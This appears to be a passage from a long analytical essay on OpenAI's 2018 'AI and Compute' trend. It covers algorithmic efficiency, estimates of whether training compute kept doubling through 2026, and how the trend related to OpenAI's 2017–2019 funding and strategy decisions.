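He leaned towards expecting faster progress because a large increase in compute might suddenly make something important possible. The main ideas behind AlexNet had existed for 10 or 20 years before there was enough compute to use them. He also thought human brains were mostly chimpanzee brains scaled up about fourfold, though he noted that this is disputed. If a fourfold increase could matter that much, so might the tenfold increase that AI was getting each year. Unlike the argument Garfinkel described, this one doesn't depend on knowing where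 the threshold is, so it can't show whether the threshold is one tenfold increase away or ten.

Koehler also raised a version of Garfinkel's worry, that progress might be getting harder if compute was growing exponentially while capabilities improved only linearly. Hernandez answered that this depended on how one measured capabilities. He thought the economic value of neural networks had grown exponentially, from almost nothing around 2010 to the value of better Google search results. But he expected that breakthroughs as important as the Transformer had come at a roughly constant rate. A constant rate is close to what Garfinkel would predict, since the compute behind each breakthrough had risen enormously.

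Hernandez thought people should also give some weight to the view that progress was slow. AI still did poorly on some of the most important problems, such as learning from few examples. Game-playing systems often needed the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes of play. He considered the compute figure much more useful for narrower questions. A chip company could use it to show investors that demand was growing, and a government could use it to see that university researchers were falling behind industry.

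### Why better algorithms multiply the effect of compute

Hernandez worried that "AI and Compute" had left some readers with a view of progress that centred too much on compute, and tried to measure the contribution of algorithms as well. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, the paper behind OpenAI's post "AI and Efficiency", measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet as network designs improved. They trained later image-recognition networks on the same collection of photographs as AlexNet, and counted the operations each network used until its five best guesses included the right answer 79.1 per cent of the time, as AlexNet's did.

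OpenAI reported that by 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have made the same training only 11 times cheaper. The 25-fold improvement Hernandez gave in the interview is for 2018, which matches the period covered by "AI and Compute".

The exact number depends on fairly arbitrary details. AlexNet's developers trained it for 90 epochs, but it was almost as accurate after 62. If they had stopped there, the measured improvement would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also adjusted how quickly the newer networks' parameters changed during training, which often made the measured improvement two to four times larger.

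Gains in compute and efficiency multiply because compute is the number of operations available and efficiency is how much each operation achieves. With ten times as many operations, each twice as useful, a laboratory can do what would previously have taken 20 times as much compute. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 300,000-fold increase in compute from 2012 to 2018 by the 25-fold gain in efficiency to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in what they called effective compute. They estimated that researchers would have needed this much more compute to reach the capabilities of 2018 by scaling up the methods of 2012.

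Compute contributed about 18 doublings to the combined estimate, and efficiency fewer than five. Hernandez and Brown described the estimate as speculative, mainly because it applies an improvement measured on one image-recognition task to all of the largest AI projects. They thought the 25-fold figure for efficiency was probably too low. Their method measures how much less compute a task needs once some system has managed it, so it leaves out the ideas that made the task possible. For example, they suggested that scaling up DeepMind's Atari-playing system to master Go could have taken 1,000 or more times as much compute as AlphaGo.

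Garfinkel's argument becomes more complicated if algorithms were also improving. The same progress had then required even more total input, so the returns were lower still, but algorithms can keep improving after companies reach the limits of what they can spend. Lohn and Musser doubted that this would make up for slower growth in compute. Halving the compute needed for the same result every 16 months makes compute only about 1.7 times as effective each year, while the 2018 trend increased the amount of compute more than elevenfold a year. Hernandez and Brown saw their result as another modest reason to expect faster progress in the short term, but a potentially large one in the long term if the gains continued.

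Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* later found that algorithms for language models had improved faster than this, with the compute needed for a given level of performance halving roughly every 8 months (plausible range 5 to 14). The difference greatly affects forecasts. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a report that estimated when AGI would arrive by comparing future compute with several estimates of what AGI might need, much as Carey had done. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown for algorithmic progress, but chose an even slower rate because she thought a task like image recognition might be unusually easy to improve on. Her forecast centred on the 2050s.

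Alexander attributes most of Cotra's error to this choice. She assumed algorithms became about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but more recent data suggest around 200 per cent. A later version of her model, with updated figures for algorithms and compute, gives a date of 2030. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply published in 2026, is more critical of the method because the hard part is estimating how much compute AGI requires.

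## Did the trend continue after 2018?

The compute used in the largest publicly known training runs stopped doubling every 3.4 months at about the time OpenAI reported the trend. It hardly grew over the next three years, then grew about fivefold a year, compared with more than elevenfold in OpenAI's data. By October 2026, the largest known run had used roughly a millionth of the compute it would have used if the 2018 trend had continued.

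### Lyzhov's test

In February 2021, Alex Lyzhov redrew OpenAI's chart with estimates for seven newer systems. He had looked for experiments that used more compute and found none. Between 2018 and 2021, the compute used in the largest known run less than doubled. In the three years before that, it had doubled about ten times, as a 3.4-month doubling time predicts.

Most of the newer systems were well below AlphaGo Zero's record. Lyzhov estimated that Meena, a Google chatbot, took 1.8 × 10^23 operations to train, slightly less than AlphaGo Zero. The largest version of OpenAI's Image GPT took perhaps 3 × 10^22. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20, less than a thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's total. Only GPT-3 seemed to have taken more than AlphaGo Zero, by a small margin.

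Staying on the trend would have taken a training run about 100 times as large as GPT-3's. GPT-3 may have cost $5 million to $12 million and chips had not improved much since, so Lyzhov estimated that such a run would cost $200 million to $1.5 billion.

The factor of 100 comes from extending OpenAI's fitted line. AlphaGo Zero lay well above that line, so a trend that starts from AlphaGo Zero requires about 1,600 times GPT-3's compute by February 2021. Lohn and Musser's line, drawn a year later, was lower and implies a factor of about 30. The largest run was far below all three trend lines.

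### Disputed estimates for AlphaStar and GPT-3

In the comments under Lyzhov's post, readers argued about AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II. It learned in a "league" of many agents, versions of itself that played against one another. The three estimates of its training compute differ by a factor of 40.

| Estimate | Agents | TPUs per agent | Days | Utilisation | Operations |
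|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier calculation, based on DeepMind's blog post | 600 | 16 | 14 | 50% | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| Lyzhov, based on DeepMind's later paper | 12 | 32 | 44 | 33% | 2.0 × 10^23 |
| A commenter's correction of Lyzhov | 12 | 32 | 44 | not given | 6 × 10^22 |

The highest estimate of AlphaStar's training compute would have kept the trend roughly on track. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months from AlphaGo Zero, it would have reached about 3.5 × 10^24 operations by January 2019, when DeepMind announced AlphaStar. Lyzhov thought the highest estimate rested on a misreading. DeepMind had written that the league ran for 14 days with 16 TPUs for each agent, but it added new agents throughout by copying existing ones. The older agents seemed to stay on only as fixed opponents, so the 600 agents would not each have trained for the full 14 days.

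DeepMind's paper in *Nature* described a later and larger AlphaStar run, with 12 agents training side by side. Lyzhov estimated that this run used about as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, but the estimate applied the speed of a TPU board, which carries several chips, to each single chip DeepMind had counted. Correcting this brings AlphaStar's compute down to less than half of AlphaGo Zero's.

Lyzhov's reading of the league is convincing, and the disagreement over AlphaStar's compute matters less than its size suggests. Even if AlphaStar had used 2.4 × 10^24 operations, the record would have kept pace until 2019 and then stalled, falling about 13 times below OpenAI's fitted line by February 2021.

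It is also unclear whether GPT-3 used more compute than AlphaGo Zero. According to Sevilla and colleagues, Lyzhov found that it used 1.5 times as much. With Carey's lower total for AlphaGo Zero, the ratio is almost two. But one reader pointed out that in the spreadsheet behind the paper by Sevilla and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero ranked first until August 2021, so GPT-3 never held the record. The same reader noted that the largest model by late 2021, Microsoft and Nvidia's language model Megatron-Turing, had used four times AlphaGo Zero's compute. That is two doublings in four years, about the pace of Moore's law.

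All of these comparisons start from AlphaGo Zero, which was an outlier. GPT-3 used 46 times as much compute as Google's 2016 translation system, which works out to a doubling about every eight months. Lyzhov's test shows that record-setting training runs stopped following the 3.4-month doubling trend, but it is weaker evidence that large training runs in general had stopped growing.

### Growth over the whole decade

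The slowdown looks milder when many more systems are included. Lennart Heim (2021), in *Transformative AI and Compute*, reported a doubling time of 6.2 months for 45 systems from 2012 to mid-2021. When a reader asked why this was so much longer than OpenAI's figure, Heim guessed that the cause was a mix of different rules for choosing systems and a real slowdown, and did not think OpenAI had misinterpreted anything.

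Heim, Sevilla and others extended the series to February 2022. They found that training compute for 93 systems since AlexNet doubled every 5.7 months, with a plausible range of 4.9 to 6.8, or grew about 4.3-fold a year. Unlike Lyzhov's measure, theirs follows all milestone systems, most of which were never near the record. Sevilla and colleagues cautioned against fitting trends to record runs, because a few unusually expensive projects can dominate the result.

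They also split the decade at December 2017, when DeepMind presented AlphaZero.

| Systems | Doubling time to December 2017 | Doubling time from December 2017 to February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 months | 4.5 months |
| Ordinary systems | 4.5 months | 4.2 months |
| Very large systems | 3.0 months (from September 2015) | 8.7 months |

In the top row, compute doubled faster in each half of the decade than over the whole decade, when it doubled every 5.7 months, because there is a drop between the two halves. The line fitted to the earlier systems ends at about 10^21 operations, while the line for the later ones starts at about 5 × 10^19, a twentieth as much, so a single line through the whole decade is flatter than either. The drop probably reflects which systems the dataset includes in each period, since the earlier period ends with a cluster of DeepMind's huge game-playing runs and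 the later one includes many modest systems.

### A slower trend or a separate class of models?

Sevilla and colleagues offered two explanations. Either all AI systems followed a single trend that slowed after 2017, from doubling about every four months to about every five, or very large models began following a separate trend in late 2015.

They favoured a separate class for the largest projects, partly because the doubling time for ordinary systems hardly changed and because a single trend failed to predict what Lyzhov found. They also believed that a sharp change in funding had set the largest projects apart, and cited rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3.

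The cost figures support only part of this. They are consistent with a sudden jump in what companies would pay for one project, but not with a class of models whose budgets grew steadily, because the costs fall over time. DeepMind's games also brought publicity that might have justified the expense, while OpenAI could sell access to GPT-3. Sevilla and colleagues said they could not tell without inside knowledge whether these were different kinds of project.

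The slower growth of the very large models is also uncertain. Their estimated doubling time of 8.7 months is based on 15 systems and has a plausible range of 5.4 to 14.6 months. This overlaps with the range for ordinary systems, 3.1 to 6.0 months, and Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that the apparent slowdown might be noise. The choice of boundary between the two classes affects the estimate less. When the researchers lowered the threshold for 2016 to 2022 so that 32 models counted as very large instead of 20, the doubling time only changed from 10.3 to 11.6 months.

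If the slowdown was real, it had several possible causes. A global chip shortage began in 2020, and GPUs in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times the recommended price in 2021. Few engineers knew how to divide the largest models efficiently among many chips. Mistakes had also become expensive to correct. After training GPT-3, OpenAI discovered that a bug had left some test questions in the training data, but it could not afford to train the model again. Companies may also have trained larger models without publishing anything about them.

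By 2024, training compute was no longer growing more slowly for the largest models than for the rest. Epoch AI, which has continued to expand the same dataset, separately analysed notable models, the largest models, the leading language models and the top models within individual companies. It recommended summarising growth in all four groups as four- to fivefold a year. The slow growth among the largest models after 2017 therefore looks like a temporary lull, prolonged because AlphaGo Zero had used so much more compute than other models of its time.

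### The record in late 2026

According to the newest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard (updated on 5 November 2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and rising about 10,000-fold in total. The estimate covers the five largest models at any time. Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of four- to sixfold a year, and even the upper end is about half the annual growth OpenAI measured.

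GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates that it used 2.1 × 10^25, nearly 70 times GPT-3's total. xAI's Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch AI's count of large models estimated to have passed 10^26, using about 4.6 × 10^26 operations in early 2025. The training run for its successor, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 and was still the largest known in September 2026.

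Grok 4 was less than a tenth larger than a model from a few months earlier, and other companies' models were smaller. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. But developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, because OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that companies were using a lot of compute on experiments to find the best training methods before committing to a long run. Neither the 2018 analysis nor Epoch AI's series counts those experiments, so a company's total compute use may have risen even if its largest training run did not grow.

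The word "known" has also become more important because leading companies disclosed much less by 2026 than they had in 2018. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) warns that its data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. When a company gives no details, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from a model's test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by 4.6 for one model.

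According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch AI's "confident" estimates should be right within a factor of 3, its "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and its "speculative" ones within a factor of 31. Errors of this size could hide a year or two of ordinary growth, but not a return to the 2018 trend. Someone may already have trained a model with 10^27 operations, twice Grok 4's total. In September 2025, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked forecasters whether anyone would train a model that large before June 2027. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, it would have reached that level in the spring of 2021.

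### Training runs and total computing capacity

A training run uses some of the world's AI chips for a limited time. Total capacity is the computing power of all those chips, which also run finished models for users, experiments, and systems that select what people see on social media. The computing power used in a training run can grow at a different rate from total capacity, and Epoch AI measures the two separately.

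| Quantity | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs, as OpenAI estimated it | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5-fold |
| Compute in training runs for frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5-fold |
| Computing power of the largest single data centre | Since August 2024 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 9 months | 2.5-fold |

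The last row covers new chips rather than all chips in use. Sales grew much faster in 2023, about sixfold in a year, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between generations of chips.

Known training runs have not grown as fast as the hardware would allow. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre in December 2025 could train 23 models the size of GPT-4 in a month. Epoch AI estimates that the largest in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. Training Grok 4 took about 246 million H100-hours, according to Epoch AI, so Colossus 2 could repeat that run in about a week if it ran as efficiently.

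Training compute has outgrown chip production because each run used a small share of the world's chips, and companies could increase that share and train for longer. Training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. But Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and the trend would reach that limit around 2027.

At the end of 2025, the leading companies could still grow by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute, and that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with a combined 20 per cent and their share grew by a third each year, they would have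 about 80 per cent within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips.

### The 2018 trend extended to 2026

AlphaGo Zero used about 1.6 × 10^23 operations in October 2017. Extending a 3.4-month doubling from there to October 2026 gives:

- 108 months ÷ 3.4 ≈ 31.8 doublings
- 2^31.8 ≈ 3.7 billion
- 3.7 billion × 1.6 × 10^23 ≈ 6 × 10^32 operations.

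Grok 4 was trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, which is below the 2018 trend by a factor of about 1.2 million. The gap widened gradually, even though training runs were growing quickly.

| Date | Largest known run | Operations | Trend from AlphaGo Zero | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 9.5 × 10^25 | 300-fold |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^28 | 4,000-fold |
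| February 2025 | Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 10^31 | 20,000-fold |
| October 2026 | Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^32 | 1.2 million-fold |

The projection is about 16 times smaller if it starts from OpenAI's fitted line instead of AlphaGo Zero, but it is still more than 70,000 times higher than the actual record for training compute. Secret training runs could not close this gap either. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4 appeared in July 2025, it would have reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by October 2026, and the trend from AlphaGo Zero would still be 150,000 times higher.

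Nobody could have carried out the projected training run of 6 × 10^32 operations. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. At the same price per operation, the projected run would cost about $590 trillion, more than five years of the world's economic output. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, equivalent to about 20 million H100s, would take about 1,700 years to complete it.

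Actual compute grew about 3,100-fold from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, or 11.6 doublings. That is one doubling every 9.3 months over the nine years to October 2026. This is longer than Epoch AI's doubling time of 5.2 months because the calculation starts from an outlier and includes both the lull after 2017 and the 15 months since Grok 4.

Those who said in 2018 that the trend had to end were right, but it ended sooner than their arguments required. Carey estimated that the trend would reach a $20 billion training run in 2021 or 2022, which set an upper limit on how long it could last, and the trend ended before then. But growth had already slowed while the largest runs cost millions of dollars, so the limit Carey identified cannot have stopped it. Brockman's forecast to Congress of five more years at the old pace was wrong. Near the end of that period, GPT-4 used thousands of times less compute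 than the trend predicted.

Training costs are still well below the $20 billion limit. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, whereas Carey's calculation implied six- to ninefold growth. Starting from Grok 4's $490 million, costs would reach $20 billion in late 2029 at 2.4-fold annual growth, or in 2028 at the 3.5-fold growth that Epoch AI now reports.

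The industry as a whole has already exceeded Carey's other limit, 1 per cent of US GDP. Epoch AI expected investment in AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, about 3 per cent of US GDP. Carey applied the limit to a single training run, whereas this investment covers all the industry's uses of its chips. Epoch AI nevertheless expects a similar constraint. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, fourfold annual growth would require total investment to more than double every year. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

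## How did the trend figure in OpenAI's own strategy?

In the summer of 2017, ten months before Amodei and Hernandez published their analysis, OpenAI's leaders decided that they needed far more compute. Emails from that summer contain a forecast of tenfold annual growth and a plan to raise hardware spending exponentially. In 2019, when OpenAI set up a for-profit company to pay for this spending, its announcement linked to the analysis but didn't give the doubling time.

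OpenAI (2024) published the emails in response to a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its co-founders. The company chose which emails to release and blacked out some passages, so they aren't a complete record. However, the people who wrote them were planning OpenAI's next steps years before the lawsuit.

### From ideas to hardware

In February 2016, Musk told Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, that he was surprised AI researchers were taking so long to work out the main concepts. Sutskever replied that the field lacked key ideas, and that computers might also be too slow, "but we can't tell". He thought large clusters of chips were well worth having, but mattered less than the top people who came up with ideas.

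By 12 June 2017, Sutskever's emphasis had changed. In an update to Musk and Greg Brockman, he distinguished between using compute to run one big experiment quickly and using it to run many at once, and he attributed 95 per cent of progress to big, fast experiments. Until recently, a large cluster had been useful only for running more experiments, because researchers couldn't divide a single one among many machines, so a university laboratory could still compete with Google. But several groups had since learned to combine hundreds of GPUs and CPUs, so they could run an experiment 100 times larger in about the same time. Sutskever concluded that the smallest cluster a competitive laboratory needed was now 10 to 100 times larger.

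Sutskever identified the size of a single experiment as the main driver of progress. Almost a year later, Amodei and Hernandez applied similar reasoning when they chose to count the compute used to train a single model.

OpenAI had also run into the problem itself while training a program to play Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. Each experiment already used more than 1,000 processor cores, even though it covered only a one-against-one version of the game and used very small networks. The program got better as OpenAI added machines, and Sutskever expected the full game to need experiments at least ten times larger. He asked for ten times as many GPUs within one or two months. Musk replied the next morning that they should find "the least expensive way to ensure compute power is not a constraint".

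In its 2024 account, OpenAI says it learned from the Dota project that it would need far more compute than it had imagined. It dates this to early 2017, although the earliest email it released on the subject is from June.

### Sutskever's forecast of tenfold growth

In an email of 12 July 2017 headed "The business of building AGI", Sutskever argued that the speed of the hardware limited what AI researchers could discover. He wrote that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. If an experiment took longer, researchers struggled to keep its details in their heads and improve on it, and if it took less time, they would train a bigger model. He compared the hardware to a particle accelerator, which has to be big enough before even the cleverest physicists can learn anything from it.

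The 7-to-10-day rule is looser than Sutskever suggested. OpenAI gave training times for nine systems in the 2018 analysis. They range from 4 to 30 days, and only two are between 7 and 10. But the broader argument holds up well, because Neural Architecture Search used about 15,000 times as much compute as Dropout, one of the earliest systems on the chart, and ran only seven times as long.

Sutskever then forecast that hardware for neural networks would become ten times faster every year for the next four to five years. He wrote that the world was used to the "comparatively leisurely pace of Moore's Law" and wasn't prepared for what this would bring. Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 3.6 months, very close to the published trend.

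However, Sutskever was forecasting the speed of hardware, which he expected to rise because companies were designing highly parallel chips for neural networks. The published trend instead describes the compute used in past training runs, which grew mainly because researchers used more chips. If hardware had become ten times faster each year while OpenAI also spent exponentially more, as Sutskever proposed, its compute would have grown much faster than the 2018 trend. In practice, hardware improved far more slowly. According to Carey's 2018 figures, the price of compute fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years.

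Despite the similar numbers, Sutskever may not have had an early version of the 2018 chart. He gave no calculation for his forecast, and DeepMind didn't present AlphaGo Zero, the system behind the 300,000-fold figure, until three months later. But OpenAI had much of the explanation for the trend before it published the numbers. Sutskever mentioned examples of architecture search and huge batches, both of which the 2018 analysis credits for the growth. Google had used about 100 times the usual compute to design an image classifier automatically, and Facebook had trained a large image-recognition model on 256 GPUs with almost no loss of efficiency.

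Sutskever also compared OpenAI's resources with those of its competitors.

| Organisation | GPUs in July 2017, according to Sutskever |
|---|---|
| Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory | About 100,000 |
| Facebook's AI laboratory | 15,000–20,000 |
| DeepMind | 5,000 rented from Google Brain for AlphaGo, plus 50 per researcher for exploratory work |
| OpenAI | 600 |

Sutskever wanted OpenAI to have 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible, the same number DeepMind had rented for AlphaGo. The GPUs would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. After that, OpenAI would have to "exponentially increase our hardware spend" each year, but Sutskever believed it could ultimately build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. He didn't explain this limit or say how fast spending should rise. Ten billion dollars is about 800 times $12 million, so a tenfold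 increase every year would reach it in about three years.

The plan also called for an "overwhelming hardware advantage". Sutskever hoped to get exclusive access to chips from Cerebras, a start-up whose design he considered far ahead of the alternatives. OpenAI's staff would grow from 55 to 200 by January 2020. Sutskever still thought several key ideas were missing, such as how a system could use what it had learned about one thing to learn another, but he now expected researchers to find them once they had enough hardware.

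The email was partly a case for raising money, and some of its forecasts were far too optimistic. Sutskever expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years. He also thought that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might use enough compute to produce AGI, given the right algorithm.

### The plan for a profit-making company

Brockman met Musk the next day and reported that Musk had told them to do what they needed to do about GPUs. They also discussed merging with Cerebras, and then whether OpenAI should remain a non-profit. Musk said that a non-profit had been the right structure at first but might not be any longer, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed.

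On 21 July, Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and suggested it might be another reason to change course. Brockman replied with a three-stage plan. OpenAI would stay a non-profit until the end of 2017, become a company for AI research and hardware in 2018, and become a government project at some later date. On 11 August, OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota, and Musk called this the "triggering event" for the next step.

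The negotiations over the terms of OpenAI's planned for-profit company failed that autumn, before OpenAI published "AI and Compute". According to OpenAI, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and to be chief executive. He left in February 2018. That December, also according to OpenAI, he told the others to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it".

Brockman, Sutskever and colleagues (2024) wrote that Musk had told them they would fail, started a competitor and then sued when they began to make progress. Musk lost the case in 2026 because he had filed it too late. His lawyers had quoted from Brockman's private diary, including the question "Financially what will take me to $1B?" This suggests that compute wasn't the only reason a profit-making company appealed to Brockman, but it doesn't show that a non-profit could have paid for the hardware.

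### The 2019 announcements

OpenAI created a new company, OpenAI LP, in March 2019. Investors and employees could earn a limited return, capped at 100 times their investment for first-round investors, and anything beyond that would go to the original non-profit. In the announcement, written by Brockman and Sutskever, OpenAI justified the change mainly by its need for compute (OpenAI, 2019). It said it had learned from experience that "the most dramatic AI systems use the most computational power", as well as new algorithms, and had "decided to scale much faster than we'd planned when starting OpenAI". It expected to have to invest billions of dollars in the coming years in cloud compute, AI supercomputers and talented staff.

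In Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI LP*, a copy of the announcement that preserves its hyperlinks, the words "computational power" link to "AI and Compute", though the text doesn't name the analysis or say how fast compute was growing. The copy dates from March 2026, so OpenAI could have added the link later, but the analysis was already ten months old when the announcement appeared. Earlier in the same sentence of the announcement, "experienced firsthand" links to posts about OpenAI's Dota program and its language model GPT-2. OpenAI offered its own projects as direct evidence and used the 2018 analysis to show that the pattern was general.

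Four months later, Microsoft (2019) announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI and that the two companies would extend Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, to handle larger AI systems. OpenAI (2019) said in a post by Brockman the same day that there had been a new leap in AI capabilities every year since 2012, in fields from vision to writing text. It attributed all of them to "innovative applications of deep neural networks coupled with increasing computational power".

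This is close to the argument of the 2018 analysis. Both start in 2012, and the text's first two examples, vision in 2012 and simple video games in 2013, match AlexNet and DQN on OpenAI's chart. But the text doesn't mention the analysis or its doubling time, and says only that increasingly powerful AI "requires a lot of capital for computational power". To pay for this, OpenAI planned to license some of its technology rather than build a product, the most obvious option, because a product would change its focus.

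Brockman expected to spend Microsoft's $1 billion in less than five years and "possibly much sooner", according to Silicon Republic's *Microsoft invests $1bn in OpenAI to develop Azure technologies*. The money greatly increased OpenAI's resources but wouldn't have kept the company on the 2018 trend for long, because by Carey's estimates a single record run would have cost $1 billion by about the middle of 2020. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model that year, cost perhaps $5 million to $12 million to train, so if OpenAI had meant to match the 3.4-month doubling in its own training runs, it was already far behind.

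OpenAI's leaders continued to talk about how much money they needed. That October, Vanian (2019) reported in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* that chief executive Sam Altman had made the prediction in the title at a technology conference, adding "probably". For comparison, the charity United Way said it raised $4.6 billion a year. Brockman called AGI "actually a really expensive endeavor" because of the computing resources it required. Vanian also noted that several experts thought AGI was decades away or more, and that Ben Recht, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, had called OpenAI a Silicon Valley "vanity project".

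### Brockman's remark and "OpenAI's Law"

The most direct evidence that the doubling time itself influenced OpenAI's strategy is Brockman's reported remark to Karen Hao that the company needed enough capital to match the doubling in compute to stay relevant. Hao's profile of OpenAI, published in *MIT Technology Review* in February 2020, drew on three days at its office and nearly three dozen interviews. Hao wrote that "mounting pressure for ever more funding" had helped to erode the company's founding ideals, in a passage quoted in the forum discussion *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general)*. The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) highlighted Hao's finding that OpenAI's public statements didn't match how it worked in private.

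Brockman was in a good position to know, since he had received Sutskever's emails, co-written the announcement of OpenAI LP and written the one about Microsoft. But he was speaking nearly two years after OpenAI published the figure and may have used it to describe a decision he had made for other reasons. In the 2017 emails, the pressure to keep up came from the results of the Dota project and the number of GPUs competitors had.

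The remark also doesn't fully fit OpenAI's position in 2020. After AlphaGo Zero, the compute used in the largest known training runs no longer doubled every 3.4 months, so OpenAI didn't have to keep up that pace to match its competitors. But whatever the exact rate of growth, it had needed a lot of money since 2017 to train models on the scale of the largest ones.

Hao returned to the subject in *Empire of AI*, a 2025 book about OpenAI, where she calls the trend "OpenAI's Law." According to Wink's published reading notes on the book, OpenAI couldn't afford the compute it needed to reach its goal, and Musk recommended that it become part of Tesla.

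The name echoes Moore's law, which had held for decades, but Amodei and Hernandez had only about five years of data and didn't predict that their trend would last. The name fits the thinking of OpenAI's leaders better, because they treated a steep rise in compute as necessary for success.

### The Foresight team and its audience

Hernandez worked on OpenAI's Foresight team, which he described to Koehler and colleagues in 2020 as one of the company's safety teams. His colleagues were mostly former physicists, and they studied the science of machine learning and broad trends in the field. Hernandez had previously advised Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, on forecasting, and "AI and Compute" was his first project at OpenAI.

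Hernandez said the audience for the Foresight team's blog posts included "all decision-makers in the world", such as chief executives, politicians, political analysts and other researchers. When Brockman and Jack Clark, the head of policy, testified to Congress, they took the findings directly to the people OpenAI's staff most wanted to reach. Clark also argued that governments should measure AI progress themselves. The Foresight team hoped that its posts would serve as examples and that officials would start tracking some of the same things.

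Hernandez thought a simple chart was well suited to this. He considered extending a trend line one of the most reliable ways to forecast, provided one had some idea of what might stop the trend. He also thought most people found it easier to understand and accept than a prediction from a panel of skilled forecasters. He gave Moore's law as an example. Someone in the 1960s who knew it would continue could have predicted the internet and smartphones, and planned investments in basic science 30 or 40 years ahead.

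This suggests that OpenAI published the analysis mainly to inform people outside the company. Except for its own Dota program, all the large training runs on the chart were by other organisations and most were described in published papers, so publishing the results gave away little that a competitor couldn't have worked out. OpenAI was more protective of its own work. Brodsky's *Cracking the 'Empire of AI'* says that details of how the company trained its models became increasingly difficult to find from early 2019.

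The Foresight team also had an internal purpose. Hernandez said its work should inform research agendas, and that better predictions made OpenAI both safer and more capable. But two of the team's other studies were probably more useful than "AI and Compute" for deciding how much to spend. *How AI Training Scales* (2018), which Amodei co-wrote, introduced a measurement that predicts how many chips can usefully work on a task at once, and found that this number was much higher for complex tasks such as Dota than for simple ones such as recognising handwritten digits. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that language models improved smoothly as they got larger, so OpenAI could estimate how good a bigger model would be before paying to train it.

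A company considering a large training run needs to know whether the extra chips will help and how much better the model will be. OpenAI couldn't learn either from the 2018 analysis, which measured only how much compute other projects had used. It could still infer from the analysis that a competitor might soon train a much larger model.

### Did the analysis guide the strategy?

The analysis probably made public a belief that already guided OpenAI. Sutskever's emails show that its publication didn't prompt the original decision to buy far more hardware. Earlier, unpublished work on the trend could have influenced that decision, since Amodei and Hernandez must have begun collecting data before May 2018. But Sutskever didn't mention any such work in either email, even though it would have strengthened his case for more money.

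The amounts of money OpenAI expected to need also suggest that the 2018 analysis did not change its plans. In July 2017, Sutskever expected the hardware for AGI to cost up to $10 billion, and in March 2019 OpenAI said it needed billions of dollars. If the analysis had changed its plans, the second figure should have been noticeably higher. When OpenAI said in 2019 that it was scaling much faster than it had planned, it was comparing itself with its plans from 2015, when it was founded.

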